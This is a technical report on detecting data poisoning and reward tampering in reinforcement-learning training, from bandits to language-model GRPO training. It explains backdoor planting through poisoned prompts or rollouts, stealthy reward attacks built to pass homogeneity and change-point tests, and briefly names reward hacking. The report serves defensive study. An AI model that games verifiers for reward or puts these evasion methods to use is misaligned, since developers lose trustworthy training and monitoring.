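# Detecting data poisoning and tampering from anomalies in reinforcement-learning training

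## How does a reinforcement-learning loop work, and where can someone tamper with it?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of machine-learning methods in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, whereas in supervised learning it is given the right answer for each training case. The model tries something and receives a score, and an update then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The same basic loop trains game-playing programs, robot controllers and the large language models behind chat assistants and coding agents.

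Data poisoning means deliberately altering the data a model learns from. In RL, that data includes the tasks, the attempts and the scores, and an attacker who can change any of these can influence the trained model. One defence is to monitor the numbers that training already produces (average rewards, gradients, token probabilities) for values that would be unlikely in a run without tampering. How much we can learn from these numbers depends on how the loop converts a change in the data into a change in the model.

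### One training step

The model being trained is the policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability. For a game agent, the input is a state, such as the current screen, and the action is a move. For a language model, the input is a prompt, and each action is the choice of the next token, a word or part of one. The policy keeps acting until the game or response ends, and one complete attempt is called a rollout, or episode. Rewards arrive along the way or only at the end, and their sum, usually with later rewards discounted, is the return.

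*Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) describes the loop as two repeating steps. At iteration k, the current policy π_k produces a batch of experience O_k, which consists of the states it met, the actions it took and the rewards it received. The learning algorithm f then computes the next policy, π_{k+1} = f(π_k, O_k). In this set-up the policy learns only from O_k, so an attacker who rewrites O_k before the update can change what the policy learns without access to the model's weights.

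During the update, most current algorithms compare each rollout with a baseline. The difference, called the advantage, measures how much better or worse the rollout did than expected. The algorithm computes the gradient, the direction to move the parameters to make the rollout's actions more probable, and multiplies it by the advantage. A positive advantage raises the probability of those actions and a negative one lowers it.

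Algorithms differ in where the baseline comes from. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used method, trains a second network, the value model, to predict the return from each point in a rollout. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train for language, where usually only the last token receives a score. GRPO instead samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline.

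### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, developers fit a reward model to those preferences, and the reward model then scores every rollout. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check scores the rollouts, using a unit test for code or a comparison with a known answer for mathematics.

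*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) defines the second arrangement precisely. For a prompt x and a response y, the verifier returns R(x, y), which is 0 or 1, and training maximises the expected value of R, which is the probability that the verifier accepts a response. The paper uses a separate indicator, c(x, y), for whether the response is correct. When R and c differ, training still optimises R, so a wrong response that the verifier accepts earns full reward. Earning reward through such a flaw is called reward hacking. It can happen without an attacker, but its traces may resemble those of an attack.

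The two reward sources can be tampered with in different places. Most attacks on RLHF have corrupted the preference data. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which corrupted preferences taught a reward model to favour very long responses, or to reward harmful ones when a chosen cue was present. RLVR has no preference labels, but an attacker can still tamper with the prompts, the stored answers or the checking code. GRPO works with either reward source. People now mostly associate it with verifiers, but the *DeepSeekMath* run scored its rollouts with a trained reward model.

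### The GRPO advantage, worked through

For a group of responses with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of response i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose a model gives eight responses to one mathematics problem, two correct (reward 1) and six wrong (reward 0). The mean of the eight rewards is 0.25, and their standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73 for each correct response and −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58 for each wrong one. In the basic version of the method, which scores only the final outcome, every token in a response gets the value calculated for that response.

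A response counts for more when its score is rare in the group. If only one of eight responses is correct, it gets about +2.65. If seven are correct, each gets only +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. If all eight score the same, r_i − mean is zero for every response and the group gives no learning signal. verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, the documentation of a library that applies the method to diffusion models, notes that this holds regardless of the absolute reward, so eight perfect answers give no more signal than eight failures.

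Some implementations don't divide by the standard deviation. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for the company's TRL training library, describes a setting that turns the division off, because dividing can bias training towards questions of certain difficulty. Without the division, the responses in the example get +0.75 and −0.25, and the size of an update depends directly on the scale of the raw reward. An attacker who can inflate rewards can then enlarge the updates, which the division would have prevented.

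Suppose one of the two correct responses contains an irrelevant sentence before its calculation. The verifier checks only the format and the final answer, so the reward is still 1 and the advantage is still +1.73. Every token in the response gets that advantage, including those in the irrelevant sentence, so the policy becomes more likely to write that sentence again. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) traces the vulnerability to this use of "a single scalar value" for a whole response, and exploits it in a setting where several machines pool their rollouts.

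The advantages in a group sum to zero (2 × 1.73 against 6 × 0.58), so a sentence that appears in all eight responses receives upward and downward pushes that roughly cancel. Unwanted text spreads when it appears more often in responses that earn high reward. An attacker therefore has to place it in rollouts that succeed, or make rollouts containing it succeed more often.

Scoring individual steps narrows the gap only slightly. In the step-wise version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later ones, so a stray sentence before several good steps still gets credit for them. Blagoev and colleagues add that even step-wise rewards do not assess every word.

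### The points of tampering

Sun and colleagues sort attacks by the quantity that the attacker changes, and give the example of a system that recommends items to users. An attacker could falsify the state by raising a teenager's recorded age, falsify the action by slipping an extra item into the list of recommendations, or falsify the reward by hiding a real click or inventing a fake one. Adding what is specific to language models gives six places:

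- Prompts and environments. The attacker changes the tasks themselves. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020) studies this for classical RL. For language models, Guo and colleagues report that poisoned prompts alone can plant a backdoor while the verifier stays untouched.
- Observations. The attacker changes what the agent perceives and leaves the world as it was. Foley, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Execute Order 66*, made tiny changes to a small fraction of training observations in two Atari games, with no control over rewards or policy, and induced misbehaviour at chosen states only.
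- Rollouts. The attacker submits or edits complete attempts, as in the stray-sentence example.
- Preference labels. In RLHF the attacker switches which response the data mark as better, and the reward model carries the error into later scores.
- The reward channel. In *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (2024) the attacker sits between environment and agent, rewrites rewards and next states in transit, and does not need to know which learning algorithm the agent uses.
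- Updates. The attacker alters gradients or weights directly, for instance as one of several machines that contribute to a shared model.

According to *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a false observation does not change the environment's dynamics, while reward poisoning changes the environment that the agent learns from. A monitor that compares observations with expected ones could therefore miss a reward attack.

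*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) also distinguishes attackers by when they tamper. Some must decide at each time step, as the agent acts, while others wait for the episode to end and then edit the stored record before the update. Both need the same access, since both have broken into the machine that runs the training, but the second kind can choose better edits because they see the whole episode first.

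*Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) distinguishes an outsider who posts poisoned data in public places, an adversary with privileged access to parts of the training pipeline, and a developer who is the adversary. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) argues that attacks on the later stages of training, including RL, assume access that ordinary web users lack. That is fair for the reward channel and for updates, but less convincing for prompts, because Guo and colleagues describe it as common for practitioners to download public datasets that an attacker has uploaded. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) also treats the curation of example runs and the fine-tuning stage as separate points where an attacker can enter the supply chain of AI agents. Monitoring the loop is a defence against outsiders and possibly against insiders who cannot edit the logs, but not against a developer who controls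 both the loop and the logs.

### What the attacker wants

An attacker's crudest goal is to degrade the policy. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the attacker corrupts rewards so that the agent learns to perform badly. Sun and colleagues formalise the goal as minimising the learner's expected return. They argue that this is usually hard for an attacker who does not know the environment, because the attacker must first discover the worst behaviour and then lead the learner to it. Short-sighted interference can backfire. In one of their examples, the attacker lures the agent into a move with a lower immediate reward, but that move leads to a state with a much higher reward.

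A second goal is to steer the learner to a target policy the attacker has picked in advance. The attacker minimises the distance between the learned policy and this target.

The third is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input. Rathbun and colleagues define it by two objectives. Attack success is the average probability that the agent takes the attacker's action in states that contain the trigger. Attack stealth is how closely the poisoned policy's earnings in each state of the clean task match what an honestly trained policy would earn. Their attack tampered with fewer than 0.05% of training observations.

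The goals leave different amounts of evidence. A degraded policy gets less reward, and someone who tests it on trustworthy rewards will notice. (The training run's own reward curve is unreliable if the attacker controls the reward channel.) A successful backdoor, by definition, leaves performance on the clean task unchanged. But it may still change gradients, value estimates or token probabilities while it is forming, and a detector can look for anomalies there.

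### What a training run records

Training libraries log a fairly standard set of quantities. Stable-Baselines3's *Logger* documents them for agents in games and simulated control tasks, and Hugging Face's manual does so for language models.

| Measurement | Definition |
|---|---|
| Mean reward | Average score of the rollouts in a batch or over recent episodes |
| Spread of reward | Standard deviation of those scores; often also the share of groups in which every response scored the same |
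| Entropy | How evenly the policy spreads its probability over the possible next actions or tokens; zero when one option has all of it |
| KL divergence from a reference model | How far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy, usually the model before RL; zero when the two agree |
| Gradient norm | The length of the gradient vector, and so the overall strength of the push on the parameters |
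| Response length | Number of tokens per response, as mean, minimum and maximum |
| Token log-probabilities | The logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to each token in a rollout |
| Value error | The gap between the value model's predicted return and the observed return; GRPO has no value model and so no such figure |

Stable-Baselines3 also logs an "approximate KL", which compares the policy before and after an update, so it measures the size of the latest change rather than the distance from a fixed reference. Alongside the value error, it logs explained variance, the fraction of the variation in returns that the value model accounts for. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the model does no better than predicting zero, and a negative number means it does worse than that. twinkle-kit, another training library, reports the average log-probability under the old and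 new policies and the difference between them. RLinf's *Training Metrics* lists the largest and smallest advantage in each batch, which are more useful than the mean for detecting a small attack.

Many runs do not record all of this. TRL leaves the KL term out by default and logs the divergence only when a user turns that term on. *训练配置参数与指标说明*, a guide to the settings and metrics of the widely used verl library, lists entropy calculation, the KL loss and log-probability calculation during rollout as off by default, with no folder set for saving rollouts. An investigator who suspects tampering after a run has ended may find little besides a reward curve.

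Most logged figures are also averages. If an attacker flips the reward of ten rollouts in a batch of 1,024 from 0 to 1, the mean reward rises by about 0.01. Stable-Baselines3 averages training reward over the last 100 episodes by default, so one altered episode has a weight of 1%. Averages help developers see whether training is working, but they dilute the small, concentrated changes that a careful attacker would make.

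### How to score a detector

A detector flags cases as suspicious. A case may be a single rollout, a prompt, a contributing machine or a whole training run, and figures for one kind do not carry over to another. The true-positive rate is the share of poisoned cases that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of clean cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are poisoned, and F1 combines precision with the true-positive rate:

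F1 = 2 × precision × true-positive rate / (precision + true-positive rate)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and depends heavily on the share of rollouts that are poisoned. If 200 of 10,000 rollouts are poisoned, a detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% flags 180 poisoned rollouts and 490 clean ones. Its precision is about 27% and its F1 about 0.41. If half of the rollouts were poisoned, the same detector would have an F1 of about 0.92. A published F1 is therefore hard to interpret without the share of poisoned cases in the test.

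### Why RL is harder to monitor than supervised learning

A supervised dataset exists before training starts, so its owner can inspect it, remove odd items and compare each item with the rest. In RL, the policy generates the data while it learns, and every update changes what the next batch will look like. Sun and colleagues list this among the difficulties for the attacker, who can alter only the current batch because future ones do not exist yet. It also makes detection harder, because the defender has no fixed population of normal rollouts to compare new ones against.

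Even without tampering, training changes nearly every quantity in the table. If a policy goes from solving one problem in eight to solving seven in eight, the mean of a 0-or-1 reward climbs from 0.125 to 0.875. Its standard deviation rises from 0.33 to 0.50 when the policy solves half the problems, then falls back to 0.33. A threshold that fits the first hour of training can therefore be wrong by the third. Some quantities also jump when the policy hasn't changed. The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* replaces the reference model with the current policy at the start of each round, which resets the KL divergence to zero. Log-probabilities can vary too. According to Hugging Face's manual, the software that generates rollouts and the software that computes gradients should in theory assign the same probabilities to the same text, but they can differ because of numerical precision and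 hardware.

The training loop can also reinforce tampering. Blagoev and colleagues show a response from an honest participant's model that contains their planted phrase. The model had learned the phrase from poisoned rollouts and now produced it unprompted. After that point, nobody needs to inject the unwanted text, because the policy generates it and the verifier rewards it. The text is also no longer improbable under the policy, so a check for improbable tokens is most likely to work in the first few updates.

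## Can a statistical test on the rewards reveal tampering?

A multi-armed bandit is the simplest problem in reinforcement learning. It has no states, only N actions, called arms. In each of T rounds, the learner pulls one arm and receives a reward drawn at random from that arm's fixed, unknown distribution. The learner's regret is the reward it loses compared with pulling the best arm every time.

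Tampering is easiest to look for in a bandit because each arm's reward distribution is fixed. If an arm's rewards average about 1.0 over its first hundred pulls and about 0.3 from then on, the drop must come from chance or interference, because the learner's own behaviour cannot change the distribution. A statistical test can show how likely a drop that large would be by chance.

### A test for drifting rewards

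*Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) builds a detector on this idea, borrowed from tests of homogeneity that hydrologists used to check whether a rainfall record came from one unchanging source. The attacker controls the reward channel and has picked a target arm that is not the best one. An attack succeeds if the learner pulls the target in nearly every round while the total change to the rewards stays small relative to T.

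For each arm, the learner keeps a running mean of the rewards so far and puts an interval around it. After n pulls of the arm, the interval extends this far on either side:

β(n, δ) = sqrt( (2σ²/n) · log(π²Nn² / (3δ)) )

Here the noise must have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and δ is the accepted risk of a false alarm. Every pull adds another interval for that arm. The intervals all estimate the same true mean, so at least one number should lie inside all of them. If none does, the learner raises the alarm.

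The constants keep the total probability of a false alarm at or below δ, even if the learner checks after every round. For one arm after n pulls, the probability that the running mean misses the true mean by β or more is at most 6δ/(π²Nn²). The sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6, so these probabilities add up to at most δ/N for one arm and δ for all N arms. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, every interval contains its arm's true mean throughout the run, and intervals that share the true mean cannot trigger the alarm.

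With two arms, σ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the half-width β is about 3.12 after one pull, 0.53 after 100 and 0.07 after 10,000. If an arm's running mean is 1.0 after 100 pulls and 0.3 after 10,000, the earlier interval runs from 0.47 to 1.53 and the later one from 0.23 to 0.37. They don't overlap, so the alarm goes off. If the mean had fallen only to 0.45, the later interval would have run from 0.38 to 0.52, and the two would have overlapped. More data makes the later interval very narrow, but the test still has to allow for the width of the earlier one.

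### What the test prevents

Earlier attacks on bandits lower the rewards of every arm except the target until the target looks best. Wang and colleagues point out that each altered arm's rewards then no longer look like draws from a single distribution, which is what the test checks for.

They prove limits for two standard learners, UCB1 and ε-greedy. UCB1 pulls each arm once, then always picks the arm with the highest sum of running mean and bonus, where the bonus is larger for arms it has tried less. ε-greedy usually picks the arm with the highest running mean but sometimes picks at random, and does so less often as the run goes on.

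The proofs depend on the first reward, r₁, which comes from the arm pulled in round one (arm 1). If the alarm has not gone off, some number lies both within β(1) of r₁ and within β(n) of arm 1's current mean. The attacker therefore cannot have pushed that mean below r₁ − β(1) − β(n). As n grows, β(n) shrinks towards zero and this lower bound approaches r₁ − β(1). If that limit is higher than the target arm's true mean, the target never looks like the better arm for long. The attacker must then give up, tamper by a total amount that grows in proportion to T, or set off the alarm.

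In the two-arm example, suppose the target's true mean is 0. If the first reward is 4, the floor is 0.88 and the attack fails. If the first reward is 1, the floor is −2.12, well below the target's mean, so the attack can succeed.

So the protection depends on luck and on the gap between the arms. Wang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the probability of detecting any attack that reliably works. In the two-arm example, that bound reaches about 95% only if the first arm's true mean exceeds the target's by roughly 5.6 times σ (3.12 for β(1), plus 2.45 to allow for an unlucky first draw). Arms that far apart are easy to distinguish anyway. The theorem guarantees very little when the arms are close, as rival products or drug doses may well be.

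### How a stealthy attack passes

Wang and colleagues define an attack as stealthy if the test detects it with probability at most δ, the test's false-alarm rate. They show that such an attack exists against both learners when r₁ exceeds the target's mean by less than β(1). Under this attack, the number of rounds in which the learner doesn't choose the target grows like log T, as does the total amount by which the attack changes the rewards.

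For most arms, the attack chooses an amount when the learner first pulls the arm, and subtracts it from that reward and every later one. The test compares an arm's running means with each other, so it can detect a change in the arm's rewards but not a constant shift present from the first pull, which cancels out. If an arm's running means would have been 1.0 and 0.9 without tampering, subtracting 2 makes them −1.0 and −1.1, and the difference is still 0.1.

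Arm 1 needs separate treatment because its first reward reaches the learner unaltered. There, the attacker keeps the running mean at the lowest level the test tolerates. Wang and colleagues describe the value of r₁ as out of anyone's control. That is fair if rewards can take any value and the attacker has not yet seen one, but many attackers will know the scale of the rewards in advance. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, study rewards between 0 and 1 and describe an attack that replaces every reward from a non-target arm with 0, beginning with the first pull. The expected number of altered rewards again grows only like log T. A stream of zeros is perfectly homogeneous, so the test of Wang and colleagues would not react to it. (A check on the spread of the rewards might, since real rewards rarely have no variation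 at all.)

The limits for UCB1 and ε-greedy also don't extend to every learner. Wang and colleagues construct an algorithm that performs about as well as UCB1 when the rewards are untampered but switches to a special routine when it receives certain exact reward values. An attacker who supplies those values can control it almost completely without being detected. Nobody would deploy such a learner, but the example means that a guarantee has to cover the learner and the test together.

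### The simulations

The experiments used 10 arms over 10,000 rounds and 30 arms over 20,000 rounds, with normally distributed rewards, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. With 10 arms, β(1) is about 0.36. Each experiment ran 20 times.

As a baseline, Wang and colleagues ran an attack published by Jun and colleagues in 2018. They varied the gap between arm 1 and the target from an eighth of β(1) to 64 times β(1). The test caught the attack with high probability, with little difference between problems with 10 arms and those with 30. It usually detected the attack on UCB1 soon after the learner had tried each arm once. Detection times varied more against ε-greedy, which chose entirely at random for the first 5,000 rounds with 10 arms and for the first 15,000 of 20,000 rounds with 30 arms, so the attacker had less reason to change the rewards heavily early on.

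The paper's stealthy attack ran to the end without triggering an alarm. Further runs tested the role of the first reward by fixing r₁ at either 0.8 or 1.2 times β(1) above the target's mean. At 0.8 the number of target pulls kept growing in line with T, and at 1.2 the attack failed, as the theory predicts.

In these idealized experiments, the defender knows σ exactly, and the test catches only an attack designed without the test in mind. The results confirm the mathematics, but they don't show how often a real attacker would fail to plan for such a test.

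### What carries over to full reinforcement learning

In full RL, the average reward rises as the policy learns, so a homogeneity test on the mean reward of each batch would flag this improvement as tampering.

The obvious fix is to condition the test on the agent's state and action. In the standard model of RL, a Markov decision process (MDP), the expected reward for taking action a in state s is a fixed number R(s, a), regardless of how often the policy takes that action there. The test can therefore treat each state-action pair as an arm and keep a separate running mean of its rewards. It has to use the immediate reward rather than the return, which also depends on what the policy does afterwards.

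β(1) grows slowly with the number of arms because N is inside a logarithm. Going from two pairs to a million raises it in the example only from 3.12 to 6.0. The main difficulty is that the test needs repeated observations of the same pair to compare. A small grid world may revisit each pair thousands of times, but a robot with continuous sensors never sees exactly the same state twice, and a language model seldom writes the same long response twice to the same prompt. Grouping similar states or prompts provides enough observations, but the policy's behaviour within each group changes as it learns, so the drift returns.

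Even where pairs do repeat, the attacker can use the same trick as in the bandit. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks in which the poisoned reward is a fixed function of state and action, R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − Δ(s, a). The attacker chooses Δ so that the target policy becomes the best one under R′, and sets it to zero for every action that policy takes. The observed rewards for each pair therefore vary no more than the true ones would. Once the learner has adopted the target policy, it receives true rewards except on occasional exploratory steps, so a monitor switched on late in training would see few altered rewards.

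That version assumes an attacker who knows the environment. Rakhsha and colleagues also give a version for an attacker who starts without that knowledge and faces a series of learners. The attacker gives the early learners random rewards, like fair coin flips, which leads them to explore everything, and uses what they find to plan the attack on the rest. Each later learner, taken alone, sees a consistent reward function from its first step. But a defender who pools the logs would find that the early learners' rewards had no connection with what they did, and that the same state and action received different rewards in the two phases, which no test within one run could reveal.

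An attack that keeps its poisoned rewards consistent may be slower. Rakhsha and colleagues cite earlier work on attacks that adjust the poisoned rewards to the learner's current value estimates, which can enforce a target policy exponentially faster than attacks with fixed rewards. Because the adjusted rewards change for the same state and action as the learner changes, a test conditioned on state and action could detect them, at least in environments small enough for state-action pairs to repeat.

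### Looking for the moment of change

A change-point test checks whether the distribution of the data changed at some point in time. It can be much more sensitive than looking at whether intervals around a running mean overlap, because the running mean mixes old rewards with new ones.

Suppose an attacker lowers the rewards of the earlier arm with σ = 1 by 0.1 after 5,000 honest pulls. By pull 10,000, the running mean has fallen by only 0.05, too little for the overlap test, which needs a shift of more than 0.3. Directly comparing the first and last 5,000 pulls gives a difference of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.02, or five standard errors. Even if the analyst tried all 10,000 possible split points, chance would produce a difference of at least five standard errors in fewer than 1% of honest runs.

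However, the greater sensitivity applies to every change, including harmless ones such as a new batch of harder tasks. A change-point test also needs a period of untampered rewards before the attack. If the reward channel was already corrupted when training began, there is no change to detect.

### Detection inside a robust learner

Some algorithms avoid assuming a constant mean by comparing learners that run at the same time. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) starts from methods that tolerate a known total amount of corruption C, where corruption means any departure of rewards or transitions from the true environment. In practice nobody knows C, and a learner is fragile if the assumed value is too low and learns slowly if it is too high.

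Wei and colleagues run several copies of a learner, each assuming a different upper limit on the total corruption (2^k for the first, 2^(k+1) for the next, and so on). In each episode the algorithm picks one copy at random, favoring those with lower limits, and updates only that copy. It then compares the copies' total rewards, scaled for how often each has been picked. Without corruption, the copies with lower limits should do at least as well as the others. If one falls behind a copy with a higher limit by more than a calculated margin, the algorithm concludes that the total corruption has exceeded the lowest limit, discards the copy with that limit and starts again from the next level.

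With high probability, the check does not fire while the true corruption stays within the lowest assumed level. Ordinary learning doesn't set it off either, because all the copies learn in the same environment over the same period. A related routine by Wei and colleagues works more like a change-point test. It tracks the gap in average reward between the policy that currently looks best and a robust learner restricted to the other policies, and begins a new epoch whenever the gap is much smaller or larger than estimated.

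The method is designed to keep regret low, and it is a coarse detector. Leaving out constants and other factors, regret grows like √T + C. For T = 10,000 episodes and corruption C = 100, that gives about 200, while earlier bounds of the form √T + C² gave 10,100, more than the learner could possibly lose. But the main version starts by assuming corruption of about √T, which is 100 here, so smaller amounts need not trigger its check. When the check does fire, it does not identify which episodes were altered.

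A fixed poisoned reward function is again the hard case. Wei and colleagues measure the corruption in an episode by the largest change to any state and action, whether or not the learner visits them. An attack that stays in force throughout, like that of Rakhsha and colleagues, therefore counts in full in every episode. C then grows in proportion to T and the guarantee becomes vacuous, even though the attacker may have altered very few of the rewards that the learner actually received. Not every environment can be attacked with so few altered rewards; *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) studies this question for a class of environments known as linear MDPs.

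### The need for a trusted reference

All the methods so far compare rewards with other rewards from the same channel. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves that this cannot work in general. In the paper's model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward that the agent observes. The function may represent an attacker, a software bug or a broken sensor. The paper's example is a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward.

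The proof pairs every possible world with an opposite. If a world has true rewards R and a corruption function C, its opposite has true rewards 1 − R and a corruption function that first undoes the reversal and then applies C. The agent observes exactly the same rewards in both, so no amount of data can tell it which world it is in. For example, if it observes 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen, those may be the true rewards or the reverse of them. The true rewards that a policy earns in the two worlds always add up to the same total, so a policy that does well in one does badly in the other. Everitt and colleagues conclude that if any corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

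Real reward channels may be less extreme, so Everitt and colleagues also consider a milder case in which only a few states are corrupt, most states give reasonably high rewards and the agent can move freely. Even then, an agent that reasons correctly about possible corruption can end up with nearly the worst result, because it knows that some states are corrupt but cannot find out which. In a class of environments with ten states open to corruption, it can lose 0.9 per step out of a maximum of 1.

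In ordinary RL, the agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, so it has no other observation that could contradict a falsely high reward. Everitt and colleagues show that if the agent can also learn about a state from elsewhere, for example from a human who reviews a recording, it can recover the true rewards under either of two conditions. Either each state is observed from at least one trusted position, or each is observed from more than 2q positions, of which at most q are corrupt. In the second case the agent can take a majority vote, so three views are enough when q = 1. The condition assumes that corruption depends on the observer's position, which fits a faulty sensor better than an attacker who can choose which observers to corrupt.

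Trusted checks cost money, and Rangi and colleagues work out how many a bandit learner needs. In their model, the learner can pay to see the true reward of a pull through a secure channel or an audit. They prove that a number of checks proportional to log T, where T is the total number of pulls, is necessary and sufficient to bring regret back to its normal level, whatever the attacker does. Their simplest method verifies every pull until it has identified the best arm with high confidence, then pulls that arm for the rest of the run. Falsifying rewards after that point has no effect because the learner no longer uses them.

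The required number of checks also depends on how close the arms' average rewards are. It scales with log T divided by the square of the gap. For a gap of 0.1, that ratio is about 920 at 10,000 rounds and 1,380 at a million, so a run 100 times as long needs only about 50% more checks. Halving the gap quadruples the number. A fixed number of checks therefore cannot guarantee full recovery from an attacker without limits, because Rangi and colleagues show that some set of arms will always be too close for the checks available. If the attacker's budget is also limited, and the attacker must commit to each change before seeing which arm the learner pulls, a limited number of checks still reduces the damage.

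A defender can also use verified rewards to detect tampering, by comparing each one with the reward the learner received. The choice of which rewards to check matters a great deal. If an attacker has altered 50 of 10,000 rewards, checking 300 at random has about a 78% chance of finding at least one altered reward. But the attack that replaces rewards with zeros alters only the rewards from non-target arms, which the learner soon pulls very rarely. Checking a single one of those pulls reveals the attack, unless the true reward was also 0.

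Rangi and colleagues leave the extension to full RL open. For a language model trained against an automatic verifier, the nearest equivalent would be to rescore a sample of rollouts with a separate, protected copy of the checking code and the reference answers. If the attacker tampered with the reference answers before anyone copied them, both scorers will give the same wrong rewards, so the protected answers need to come from an independent source.

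## What do the training curves of game-playing and robotic agents show under attack?

Agents that learn video games or walking gaits rarely repeat a state, so their developers can't rely on a bandit test and usually watch the return curve, a plot of the average return per episode during training. An attack can make the agent worse at its task and can also falsify the rewards used to compute the curve. A bonus for bad behaviour does both, and the two effects can cancel out in the curve. To measure the agent fairly, developers need test episodes with rewards that the attacker can't change.

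### Attacks that make the agent worse

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who can raise or lower each reward by at most Δ. The victim uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected return from each action in each state and usually takes the action with the highest entry. An adaptive attacker chooses each change based on the current table, while a non-adaptive attacker uses a fixed poisoned reward function, as in the attacks of Rakhsha and colleagues.

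The main example is a row of five cells. Each move earns a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal at the right-hand end earns 1. The attacker wants the agent to walk into the wall whenever it is in the leftmost cell. Under a hand-designed adaptive attack with Δ = 1, the agent's policy differed from the target for only about 30 of 100,000 steps, and a version refined by machine learning cut this to 13. Under a non-adaptive attack with Δ = 0.2, the policy differed for about 9,430 steps.

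The return curve would reveal very little here. Episodes start next to the goal, so the corrupted agent still walks straight to it and hits the wall only when random exploration carries it to the far end. But anyone who looked at the rewards one by one would notice the tampering, because a change of 1 is ten times the penalty for a move, and unaltered rewards in this environment take only a couple of values. The attacker can't avoid this by making smaller changes without losing the attack's speed, since at Δ = 0.1 the adaptive attacks did no better than the non-adaptive ones.

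Zhang and colleagues also prove that small enough changes cannot stop the agent from eventually learning the correct policy. This holds whatever the attacker does, provided Δ is below (1 − γ)/2 times the smallest gap in value between the best action and the next best in any state, where γ is the discount factor. In the five-cell example, γ is 0.9 and the limit is 0.0069. To protect the final policy, a monitor would therefore only need to catch every change larger than that. This is easy when honest rewards are fixed numbers, but hopeless when they vary from one visit to the next by far more than 0.0069.

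In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues attacked a deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network. The task was CartPole, which gives a reward of 1 for every step that the agent keeps a pole upright. The agent had already learned to balance the pole for the full 200 steps when the attack began. Its performance then collapsed, much faster than when a cruder attacker subtracted 1.1 from every reward. The paper plots the drop but doesn't give its size. An observer wouldn't need a clean run for comparison, because they could compare the collapse with the earlier plateau. Episodes would also become shorter, which an attacker who controls only the rewards can't hide. Zhang and colleagues don't give the share of rewards altered in either experiment. They also don't claim that the attack is stealthy or test a detector, so Δ is only a limit on the attacker's power.

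*Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* assumes a much less informed attacker, who knows neither the learning algorithm nor how the environment works. The more damaging of its methods shown below penalises the agent for taking arbitrarily chosen actions. The agent learns to avoid them, including some it needs. The comparison method adds or subtracts the same amount of reward at random moments. The results are for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, trained with a standard algorithm called TD3. They show the best return the agent's policy ever achieved on the true task, averaged over ten runs.

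| Share of steps altered | Penalties on chosen actions | Changes at random moments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,502 | 3,502 |
| 0.1% | 3,443 | 3,580 |
| 0.5% | 2,845 | 3,524 |
| 1% | 159 | 3,482 |
| 2% | 23 | 3,021 |

Applied at 1% of steps, the chosen penalties reduced the agent's return by 95%, while random changes of the same size barely reduced it. Other learning algorithms were less affected. With one called SAC, the same penalties at 1% of steps reduced the best return only to 2,220 on average, and runs varied widely.

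How much an attack lowers the logged rewards is a poor guide to how much it harms the agent. In Hopper, the attack changed each altered reward by 25. Deductions of that size on a random 1% of steps lower the logged return of a 1,000-step episode by about 250, or 7%, and the agent still learns to hop. Penalties on particular actions can disappear from the log. In a test on another task, MountainCar, the agent rarely took the penalised actions after the first few rounds of training, so the attack had few rewards left to alter. From then on, the logged return was accurate but low.

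Whether anyone would notice the attack depends on what they know about the task. On a well-known benchmark, an agent that earns 159 when other people's agents earn 3,500 has obviously failed. On a new task, the same result looks like a badly tuned run, since many honest runs also stall. Individual rewards would reveal more. In Hopper, the worst and best policies differ by about 4 in average reward per step, whereas the attack changes a step's reward by 25. Across the eight environments tested, the change was between 3.3 and 6.7 times the corresponding range. An early Hopper episode with a true return of 300 and 20 penalised steps would appear in the log as −200, although the paper puts the lowest expected return at 0. A simple check for impossible values would catch that. The attack would be harder to detect in tasks that occasionally give large honest rewards.

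The paper treats an attack as stealthy if it stays within caps on the share of steps altered, the change per step and the total change per episode. It asserts that an attack beyond these caps would be easy to detect, but its main experiments measure damage and don't run a detector. The caps are also high. In MountainCar, the attacker could change the rewards of one episode by a total of 200, although the best and worst policies differ by only 100.

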